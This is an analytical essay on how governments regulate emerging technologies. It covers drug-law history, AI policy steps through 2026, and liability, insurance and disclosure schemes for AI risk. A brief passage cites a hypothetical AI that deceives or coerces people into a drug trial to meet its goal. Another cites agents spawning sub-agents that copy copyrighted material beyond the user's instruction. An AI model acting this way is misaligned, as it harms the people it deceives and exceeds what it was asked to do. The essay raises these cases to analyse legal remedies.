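A law passed soon after a disaster fits all three theories, so such cases don't help much in choosing among them. More informative questions are whether the law had been proposed before the disaster, whether it would have prevented the harm, and whether governments ever act when nobody has been hurt.

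### Two drug laws that followed tragedies

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Nobody had tested the mixture for safety, because the law didn't require it. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an elixir, which meant that it contained alcohol, when it contained none.

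The Roosevelt administration had been trying to replace the old drug law since 1933, but its bill had stalled. Congress passed a new law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. Kingdon's theory explains why there was a bill to pass, but the disaster also changed the bill's contents. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies show a new drug was safe before selling it, which the stalled versions had lacked. This was the most important clause in the law. It was a quick reaction to a scandal, and it would probably have stopped the elixir.

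The next major reform followed a drug disaster that happened mostly outside the United States. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market by using the 1938 law to withhold approval, because she thought the evidence of safety was inadequate. But the company that hoped to sell it there had still given it to more than 1,000 doctors to try on their patients.

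Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over high prices. Other senators had already gutted his bill when the Washington Post reported in July 1962 that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve thalidomide. That October, Congress passed a stronger version, which required companies to prove with controlled trials that a new drug worked. But thalidomide was an effective sedative that was unsafe, and the existing safety rule had already kept it off the American market. Kefauver's proposals on patents and prices, his original focus, did not survive.

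This is close to Kingdon's description of people attaching a ready solution to a problem that happens to arise. The law may still have been a good one. When the FDA reviewed older drugs under the new standard, it found more than 1,000 products ineffective. But the number of new drugs reaching the market each year fell by more than half, and in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists attribute part of the fall to a slowdown in drug discovery that also affected other countries.

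Both stories are famous because they ended in major laws, so they are weak evidence of how often disasters lead to regulation. Anyone estimating the frequency would also have to count the disasters after which legislators did nothing.

### Two technologies that governments regulated early

In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked other scientists to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA spliced together from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a bacterium found in the human gut might acquire genes that caused cancer. Laboratories generally complied, although nobody had been hurt. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded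 much of the research, issued guidelines on that model in June 1976.

A laboratory that ignored the NIH guidelines could lose its federal funding. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, as experiments continued without accidents. Because those experiments took place under the precautions, their safety record did not prove critics' claim that the scientists had overreacted. The rules were also easy to loosen once there was evidence of safety.

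The guidelines did not bind private companies, and Congress considered several bills to extend them but passed none. The Asilomar meeting also avoided the subject of biological weapons, and the Soviet Union later used recombinant DNA in its weapons programme.

Britain's embryo law began with a success, the birth in England in 1978 of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. Four years later the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament adopted both in 1990.

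The birth may count as a focusing event by Birkland's definition, since it was sudden, rare and instantly famous, and showed many people that harm was possible. But the law took twelve years. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give preliminary approval to a private member's bill that would have stopped almost all embryo research, and the bill failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. In 1990 members voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days. An immediate response to public feeling might well have produced a ban, and the delay gave the specialists time to make their compromise acceptable.

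Where rules came early, few people did the risky work, and somebody already had power over them. NIH could withhold grants. In Britain, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body in 1985, five years before the law. The scientists also had reasons to want rules. American biologists worried about lawsuits and about what Congress might write without them, while British embryologists had just seen how close they were to a ban. Little money was at stake compared with what came later.

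Industries sometimes ask for regulation because it serves their financial interests. American aviation companies lobbied for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought flying would not become a large business until the government made it safer. But they were reacting to years of crashes that were already driving customers away.

Advanced AI has few developers, which should make early action easier. But it also involves enormous investments and competition between states, which the biologists at Asilomar faced to a much smaller degree. Two successes also can't prove that the conditions they shared were enough, because other technologies may have met all of them without anyone acting.

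### What came before each step on AI

A newsworthy AI event precedes almost every decision about AI. If such events happen at random and average two a month, the chance of at least one in the 30 days before any given date is 1 − e⁻², or 86 percent. An event just before a decision is therefore very weak evidence that the event caused it. The evidence is stronger if officials were not already working on the measure, if the measure addresses what the event revealed, and if the people involved say the event influenced them.

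| Date | Step | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | A promise by its incoming president in 2019 |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an order on AI safety | The release of ChatGPT 11 months earlier, and voluntary commitments by developers |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on rules for general-purpose models | French proposals in 2022, then ChatGPT |
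| January 2025 | President Trump repeals Biden's order | The November 2024 election |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | A failed attempt in Congress to block such laws |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump asks developers for early access to models | Anthropic's Mythos model, and a draft order postponed in May |
| Mid-June 2026 | The government makes Anthropic take Fable offline | Fable's release a few days earlier |
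| July 27, 2026 | The EU's Digital Omnibus postpones part of the AI Act | Pressure from industry and governments, and late technical standards |
| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Public warnings from AI companies |

No disaster appears in the right-hand column. Elections, new capabilities and lobbying do.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act began as anticipatory regulation. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use and set strict duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during negotiations over the law. The final law has a chapter on general-purpose models, with basic duties for all of them and further duties for those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

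France proposed extending the EU AI Act to general-purpose models before ChatGPT existed. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) dates the proposal to about 18 months before France turned against the idea in late 2023, which puts it in the first half of 2022. ChatGPT therefore can't have been the source of the idea, though it very likely made the rules more urgent and more detailed.

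ChatGPT also helped create the opposition by setting off a rush of investment in AI. In June 2023 the French startup Mistral raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that high compliance costs could kill the company. By the end of the year, France, Germany and Italy were jointly arguing for voluntary self-regulation instead. Callander's race between learning officials and a growing industry took place within this single negotiation, and the officials won this time, since the chapter became law.

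The AI industry did better in 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to begin on August 2, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force six days earlier, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). No new evidence had shown that these uses were safer than lawmakers had thought.

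Kraus reports that in the first half of 2025, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the act, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI. The Trump administration was also lobbying against the act. The bodies writing the technical standards that companies would follow had fallen behind, which gave even supporters of the act a reason to wait. Because all these pressures pushed in the same direction, we can't tell from the order of events how much each one mattered.

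The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, starting in December 2026. The ban followed public anger around the start of that year over sexualised images from xAI's chatbot Grok. European lawmakers thus quickly added a rule against a widely seen harm while delaying rules against harms that most people had not seen.

### The United States, from repeal to early access

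The first American reversal happened because Trump campaigned on repealing Biden's order, won, and repealed it on his first day in office. His administration then opposed AI regulation at home and abroad. Its July 2025 action plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Kraus attributes this attitude partly to competition with China and partly to a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is a cover for left-wing social policy. In December 2025 Trump signed an order on federal preemption of state AI laws, which means using federal power to override them. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) treats that order as the background to the one he signed in June 2026.

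President Trump's June executive order asks developers to give the government access to certain new models for up to 30 days. The arrangement is voluntary, and agencies had until August 1 to design it, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order also sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of power grids and hospitals can find and fix software weaknesses.

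Accounts differ on when the 30 days fall. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, says they come before a wider release. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), both from firms that advise companies on federal policy, say the government's 30 days come before the developer gives access to other trusted partners, who may get the model ahead of the public. If the firms are right, officials could have more than 30 days before the public can use a model.

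The most likely cause is Mythos, a model that Anthropic described as too dangerous to release publicly. Cameron reports that Mythos partly inspired the earlier draft of the order. A summary from the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) warns of models that can find unknown software flaws and exploit them with little human help, and much of the order is about defending computer systems against such attacks. General unease about AI would not explain this narrow focus. Mythos also comes closer to Birkland's definition than ChatGPT did, because it threatened an identifiable group, the owners of vulnerable software.

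Mythos doesn't explain what happened between the draft and the signature. Politico published a leaked draft on May 22 (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The White House had already invited leading AI executives to a signing when it abruptly postponed the order (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The version Trump signed on June 2 was almost the same, but the May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days. BGR says some industry officials wanted 14. The final figure fell between those two, which suggests a compromise with the companies, although the agencies might have had their own reasons to shorten the period.

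The order seems to be less than the fundamental shift Cameron calls it. Its opening section still refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and a developer can decline to share a model without breaking any rule in the order. The change was that the administration now accepted that some models were dangerous enough for the government to examine first.

Within two weeks the administration went much further. Days after Anthropic released Fable, it forced the company to take its most powerful models offline, citing national security, according to *Anthropic Pulls Flagship AI Models After White House Intervention* (Prior, 2026). On June 15 Anthropic met Commerce Department officials to try to end the suspension. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that some people accused the company of recklessness, while more than 100 cybersecurity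 experts asked the government to reverse its decision. The models returned, and Anthropic released an updated Fable in November.

The intervention can't have prompted the order, because it came later. It also wasn't an application of the order's access scheme, which was voluntary and not due for another six weeks. It is better evidence of how quickly a government can act when it doesn't need a new law. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority similarly blocked ChatGPT under existing privacy rules about 120 days after its launch. Acting this quickly has drawbacks, because companies can't prepare for a decision that no published standard describes. The experts' protest also shows that informed people disagreed about whether stopping Fable made anyone safer.

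The final step came in September, when AI company leaders warned publicly about the dangers of their own technology. Trump called the issue a "hoax" on social media, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But Johnson also said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. Two weeks later, Trump presented the accord.

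The warnings probably led to the meeting, since Johnson announced it while answering questions about them, but they don't explain why the result was a voluntary accord. Congress had several bills, including one from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Neither party had united behind any of them, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune had not yet released the bill he was working on. Kingdon would have expected little to come of so much attention without an agreed solution. The accord was close to the self-regulation that Johnson had wanted from the start.

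### Does public attention lead to regulation?

A study posted on an online forum compared worldwide news coverage of AI and nuclear energy, and Google searches for each subject, with a list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release to one a month afterwards. The period after the release also had the most sustained positive news coverage of AI and the largest jump in searches for it.

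The amount of news coverage did not help predict regulation once search interest was taken into account, nor did it predict searches (p = 0.905, where a value near 1 means no sign of a link). Search interest did predict more favourable coverage (p = 0.006), which suggests that journalists were following the public rather than leading it. The tests were inconclusive on whether public attention drives regulation, since attention, news coverage and regulation may all have risen together because AI was improving.

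The data could hardly have settled the question, because at those rates there were only about 14 regulatory events in the nearly eight years before ChatGPT and 37 in the three years after, and a single change at the end of 2022 accounts for most of the pattern. The finding about favourable coverage challenges the idea that governments respond only to fear, but average tone can be misleading. Most AI stories are about products and investment, and officials may have been responding to a smaller number of alarming ones.

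A count of regulatory events also doesn't show whether governments are tightening or loosening the rules. People stayed interested in AI between 2023 and 2025, yet policy in many democracies reversed. In 2023 the G7 group of large economies produced a code of conduct for AI developers that covered testing for biological threats. Kraus points out that the group's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Attention seems to make governments act on AI, but what they choose to do depends more on who holds office and what those people already believe.

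The forum study also compared how long governments took to act after ChatGPT's launch. China enacted rules on generative AI within 258 days by building on its existing algorithm rules. Biden's order, which relied on a Cold War law, took 334 days, and the EU's agreement took 373. These governments were all responding to the same event and the same headlines, and much of the difference in timing came from the legal powers each already had, which is also why Italy was first.

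### The case against raising the alarm

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that people who fear advanced AI may regret raising public alarm to get it regulated. Once the public cares strongly about an issue, policy depends more on the general political mood than on the merits of a proposal. If AI becomes the accepted explanation for unemployment, people will blame it for job losses it didn't cause. Politicians will also use concern about AI to advance causes they already have. For example, a senator who has spent a career fighting large corporations will want a bill against them, whatever the technical problem is.

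The danger is greatest for rules that have to be precise. Leicht thinks that heavy-handed safety laws could push developers to use their best models privately instead of releasing them, which would leave the public with less influence over them. He accepts that public attention is effective at blocking proposals. The coalition that defeated federal attempts to block state AI laws ranged from musicians in Nashville to people who expect AI to destroy humanity. Its members only had to agree on what they opposed, and they are now divided over which laws to pass.

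Leicht therefore advises both sides to settle the delicate questions quietly, before most voters are paying attention, and to prepare sensible versions of the ideas that politicians are bound to want later. He acknowledges that this sounds undemocratic, but argues that elected representatives may try to solve a problem during their term and let voters judge the result.

The drug laws partly support his view. In 1962 a safety scandal led to a law about whether drugs worked, because that was the proposal at hand. But the deaths in 1937 led Congress to add the right rule within months, so public outrage can also improve a bill. Birkland (2018) is similarly cautious about the idea that focusing events lead governments to the "real" problem. Such events give advocates better arguments, which can serve a bad proposal as easily as a good one.

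After a warning, officials can hold hearings and revise a draft, but after a catastrophe they would probably pass whatever was available. Kraus argues that leaders who ignore the dangers now may have to act later under intense time pressure, without the institutions or trust they would need. If so, the worry about rushed rules is a reason to start work on them sooner.

Quiet negotiation is also biased, in favour of those who take part. While the White House was drafting the June order, AI companies were following it but few voters were, and the government's time to examine a new model fell from 90 days to 30.

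## Liability and insurance

A developer can lobby against a new rule before it takes effect. It has less influence over liability, the legal duty to compensate people it harms, because much of that law is older than AI and judges apply it case by case. Liability applies after harm occurs, but it can change behaviour in advance. If a developer faces a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost it $100 million in compensation, a precaution that halves the chance saves it $5 million on average. The developer has a reason to take the precaution if it costs less than that, even if no official has thought of it.

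For this to work, victims have to know who harmed them, win their case and collect the money.

### What victims have to prove

| Rule | What a victim must prove | What the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer took less than reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Compensation, but nothing if it took reasonable care |
| Strict liability | The developer's product or activity caused the harm | Compensation, however careful it was |
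| Punitive damages | Usually that the developer was also malicious or reckless | An extra sum on top of compensation |

In theory, a developer is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. But Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that in practice courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry. If no developer takes a certain precaution, a victim will struggle to show that one of them should have.

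Suppose a precaution costs $10 million, prevents expected harm of $30 million and leaves expected harm of $5 million. Under strict liability, a developer takes the precaution even if no rival does, because doing so saves it $20 million overall. It also has to count the remaining $5 million when deciding whether to release the system. Under negligence, the victims bear that $5 million if the developer has taken the precaution. But strict liability also makes companies pay for accidents they could not have prevented at a reasonable cost, which may discourage useful products.

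Punitive damages can make up for harm that never reaches a court. If only one victim in four wins a case, a developer that pays ordinary compensation pays for only a quarter of the harm it causes. Paying four times the harm in each case it loses would give it the right incentive.

AI makes fault and causation harder to prove. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they aren't legal persons. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

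Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine what goals an AI system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and to use the answers as evidence about the people who built and used it. A developer that left out an obvious safeguard would then find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the result. This would help most with proving fault. Even under strict liability, if a criminal used a chatbot while making a weapon, the victims would still have to show that the chatbot made a difference, and the developer would reply that the criminal caused the harm.

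### Losses larger than the company

Even victims who win in court may not collect all they are owed, because a developer can't pay more than it owns. This limit also weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions. In a hypothetical example, a disaster would cause a loss of $1,000 billion, and a $2 billion precaution would cut its chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by $5 billion, so it is well worth taking. But a developer with $50 billion in assets would reduce its own expected payments by only $0.25 billion. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer declines it.

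Now suppose the government requires the developer to carry $500 billion of insurance. A fair premium, meaning one equal to what the insurer expects to pay out, would be $5 billion without the precaution and $2.5 billion with it. Spending $2 billion on the precaution saves the developer $2.5 billion in premiums, so it takes the precaution.

The insurer has to be able to observe the precaution. Otherwise it will charge the same premium either way, and the developer will decline again. The cover also has to be at least $350 billion for the precaution to pay for itself. This allows for the $0.25 billion that the precaution saves the developer on its own $50 billion, which is still at risk because the loss exceeds the cover. Trout estimates that any company could buy at most about $20 billion of insurance, and that all American property and casualty insurers together have around $1,100 billion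 in spare capital. With $20 billion of cover, the developer would save $0.35 billion in total and still decline.

The example may understate how much owners fear a disaster, since bankruptcy would also cost them the company's future profits. If they value the whole company at $400 billion, halving a 1 percent chance of losing it is worth $2 billion to them, the same as the cost of the precaution. However, Trout cites a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a company that mainly fears running out of money takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest. A startup that loses money every month and has to keep up with its rivals may well be in that position.

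Trout cites evidence of the basic problem from outside AI. Several studies of environmental damage found that companies took less care when they could not pay for the harm, and a study of oil and gas drilling by Boomhower found that compulsory insurance helped.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages for near misses, accidents that did limited harm but could easily have been far worse. No company could pay for the worst disasters and no insurer would cover them, so nobody could collect compensation afterward. Punitive damages for near misses would make developers pay for that risk earlier.

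One of Weil's examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Ordinary compensation would cover their injuries, but the incident also reveals that the developer released a system that would harm people to reach its goal. A more capable system with the same flaw might have harmed far more people.

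Suppose releasing such a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident that causes $10 million of harm and ends up in court. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million. To make the developer bear that loss, the court would have to add $1 billion to the compensation each time the smaller accident happened.

That is 100 times the harm in the case. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. The proposal therefore needs new legislation, or judges would have to change their views considerably.

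The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $100 million, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two figures. Large awards would give developers more reason to hide near misses or settle quietly with the victims, so nobody else would be warned. Some dangerous systems might cause a disaster without a near miss first.

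A regulator deciding how much safety to demand would face the same estimation problem, so the objection is not specific to Weil's proposal. The risk of concealment is a more serious objection. A duty to report incidents would reduce that risk, provided the penalty for hiding one was large compared with the damages award.

### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance could make developers less careful, because a company with cover has less to lose from an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers respond by inspecting clients, making them pay part of any loss, charging careless ones more, and refusing cover to those who neglect basic precautions. Trout asks when the benefits of these measures outweigh the harm from moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells standards and insurance for AI agents, though two research organisations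 funded the study.

Trout thinks insurers can improve little when it comes to ordinary product failures, because customers already punish companies for unreliable products. Trout thinks insurers could help most with rare disasters that harm people other than the customers.

To see whether developers are judgment-proof, Trout asked whether they could pay an unexpected $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Small startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors to put in more money just after a disaster.

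Those figures date from 2025, when Trout put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). But it also made an operating loss and had about $895 billion in future spending commitments. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers would compete with victims for its remaining assets.

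Trout concludes that developers being judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages they owe, is not the main reason to bring in insurers. This contradicts an argument Trout made a year earlier. The conclusion is sound for losses of $20 billion, but Trout chose that figure because it is roughly the most that insurers could cover. Large developers can pay for smaller losses themselves, and neither they nor insurers can pay for much larger ones.

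The better argument for insurance is that an insurer covering all the developers doesn't care which one wins the race, so it can demand the same minimum precautions from each. It also has a stronger reason than any one developer to fund safety research, because a developer's rivals can copy much of what it discovers, while the insurer benefits whichever client uses the discovery. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles. Insurers may also correct for overconfidence. The founders who build powerful systems fastest are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger, while insurers tend to charge more when they are unsure about a risk.

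Insurers have a mixed record of reducing harm. Trout reports that insurance against routine pollution sometimes led to more of it, while insurance against rare and severe pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, reduced harm. Drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30 percent safer, though they were already safer than average. Schwarcz and Wolff found cyber insurers hiring lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information. An insurer can save money by preventing harm or by making it harder to prove, and Trout favours strict liability because it leaves less to argue about in court.

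Trout proposes requiring a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes, including the biological attacks and infrastructure failures that insurers normally exclude. Developers could not buy this cover from an insurer they own outright, because that insurer would have no reason to challenge its parent company. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for premiums of 6 to 10 percent of that amount, but the market would probably fail above $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurers into a joint pool.

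The price of such a policy would have little effect by itself. In the earlier example, $2 billion of cover would lower the fair premium by just $10 million, and no developer would spend $2 billion to save that. The scheme would work mainly through the conditions the insurer attached. A monopoly insurer could stop a developer from operating by refusing cover, which is a lot of power for a body that the developers might own. Trout regards mutuals as the most effective insurers because members watch one another. But members who all want to move faster could agree to lax conditions.

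Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout accepts that this will be hard, but replies that premiums could at least rise with the scale of a company's operations. He adds that insurers can require specific protections even when they can't price them. Charging by scale would discourage developers from expanding too fast, but it would not reward them for taking more care.

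### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s American utilities largely refused to build nuclear power stations because they could not buy enough insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry private insurance and promised government help with larger losses. It also capped their liability, and from 1959 to 1982 the limit was $560 million per accident, according to *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020). The plant's operator is liable even if a supplier was at fault, and after the most serious accidents victims don't have to prove negligence.

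In 1975 Congress added a layer in which nuclear operators insure one another. If an accident costs more than the operator's own policy will pay, every operator in the country contributes. Trout reports that this shared cover eventually replaced the government's original promise to pay. The Paris Convention, which covers much of Europe, has similar layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists them as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states jointly.

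American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the private policies, employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect plants. Plants that do badly may have to pay a surcharge. Its safety ratings tend to agree with the federal regulator's reports, so the insurers seem able to tell safer plants from less safe ones.

Insurers seem to have judged the overall danger of nuclear power better than the government did. A 1981 study used premiums to infer that insurers expected one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's latest estimate at the time was one in every 20,000 years. In a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies an accident every 4 years, and the government's implies one every 200. A 1992 analysis of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Some of this accuracy may have been luck, since insurers charge extra for any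 risk they don't understand.

Insurance did not prevent the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, although the plant's operator had been a client of American Nuclear Insurers. Nuclear operators had also been insuring one another for four years, but they would owe money only after a disaster, and Trout notes that they created no effective system for policing themselves until one happened. This suggests that companies change their behaviour more when they have to pay in advance than when they might have to pay later.

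After the accident, the operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer that requires its members to join the institute. The institute once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by taking warnings he had ignored to his board and the federal regulator. Insurers have clearly paid attention to safety, but there is much less evidence that they prevented accidents. Federal inspectors also monitored the plants and could revoke their licences, and nobody knows how the industry would have behaved without insurance.

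Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar system for AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for "critical AI occurrences", events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. They would have to buy insurance against this liability. Making one party liable reduces litigation and lets insurers concentrate their money on a few policies, and the limit keeps premiums affordable.

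The argument for a limit depends on the precautions available. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. But with a $200 billion cap and full insurance, the precaution in the earlier example would save the developer $1 billion and cost $2 billion, so the developer would not take it. Making only developers liable also means that a business that used a model recklessly would no longer be liable for the resulting harm.

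*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI, but accepts that the causes and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Critics object that nuclear weapons are under central control and face physical limits that software does not. The paper replies that it is comparing AI with civilian power stations.

Even the comparison with nuclear reactors has weaknesses. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, so an engineer can inspect it year after year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so an inspection may soon be out of date. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Some of the worst possibilities involve criminals deliberately misusing a model, a risk that insurers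 have always found hard to price or control.

### Liability law in 2026

Congress has passed no general law on AI liability, although the draft SAFE AI Act contains some liability terms. Victims in the United States therefore rely mostly on ordinary state law. Under product liability, some of them would not have to prove negligence. But the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines a product mainly as tangible property, and courts are still deciding whether AI software counts as a product.

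In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties later settled before a final ruling. In October 2026 the company, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). A buyer has since offered just over $32 million for its platform. Anyone who still has a claim against the company may have to share what is left with other creditors, whether or not lawsuits caused the bankruptcy.

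California has dealt with one problem that Mukherjee and Chang describe. Under AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Victims still have to prove the rest of their case. Some proposals would instead reduce liability, for example for developers that a private body has certified.

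The European Union is about to make it easier for individuals to claim compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove a defect but not negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective or that it caused the harm if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

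The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, and businesses can't claim under it. The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, would have helped with some of the claims this leaves out. Neither measure would have required developers to carry insurance, so European victims of a very large disaster could win in court and still receive little because the developer couldn't pay.

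### What insurers will cover

Most insurance against AI accidents is unintentional. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" as of March 2026, meaning that it came from general policies that never mention AI. An insurer that doesn't know it is covering a risk can't charge for it or ask the client to reduce it.

Insurers have begun to remove cover for harm caused by AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such forms. Existing policies also almost always exclude war, nuclear accidents and failures of critical infrastructure, so there is very little insurance against an AI catastrophe.

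Insurance exclusions for AI can improve incentives, since a business that has to bear its own losses has more reason to demand a safer model. But they also mean that someone injured by a small company's AI agent may get no compensation.

A few insurers now sell policies for AI that cover problems such as invented facts and leaked data. The largest of these policies pay up to $50 million. Trout's compulsory policy would be 40 times that size, and the precaution in the earlier example would need 7,000 times the $50 million. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers share data on accidents and agree on standards. The lead author's employer would profit from that market, so the forecast deserves some caution.

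The main obstacle is that clients could all suffer losses at once. Three developers supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses use, so a single defect could produce claims from thousands of policyholders. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model for now. This exclusion would protect insurers, but the policies that developers' customers buy would no longer cover the developers' own mistakes. It would also be hard to enforce, because without good records nobody can tell whether the model or the customer's settings caused a loss.

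Insurers can also withdraw suddenly. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then refused to cover terrorism. Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. The government then promised to share future losses but does not charge riskier clients more, and Trout cites evidence that this has made insurers less careful.

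Trout suggests that the government could charge AI developers in advance for disasters too large for insurers to cover, and charge less to those that take more care. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the charge would not depend on a near miss. In the earlier example, a fair charge for the full $1,000 billion would fall by $5 billion if the developer took the precaution, more than enough to persuade it. But officials would have to estimate the danger and check that the precaution was in place, and an agency as small as CAISI would find that difficult.

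## Disclosure, audits and private verification

Insurers and governments can reward careful AI developers only if they know which ones are careful. A government with few inspectors can have others find out. A disclosure law requires developers to publish what they do about safety or report it to officials. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the developer's account is true. Under certification, a government-approved private body decides whether a developer meets a standard, and its certificate has legal consequences. Supporters call such a body an independent verification organisation.

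### How disclosure can change conduct

A duty to disclose can affect a developer even if nobody reads the result. A company that must describe its safety tests has to run some or admit that it runs none. Customers, insurers and investors who read the description can favour developers with better tests. A regulator can also fine a company for breaking a promise it has published.

Readers don't always respond, even to simple information. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by 20 percent. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A huge salmonella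 outbreak had hit Southern California just before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen anyway. Readers of AI safety reports are more expert than restaurant customers, but the reports are much harder to judge than a hygiene grade.

### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Europe

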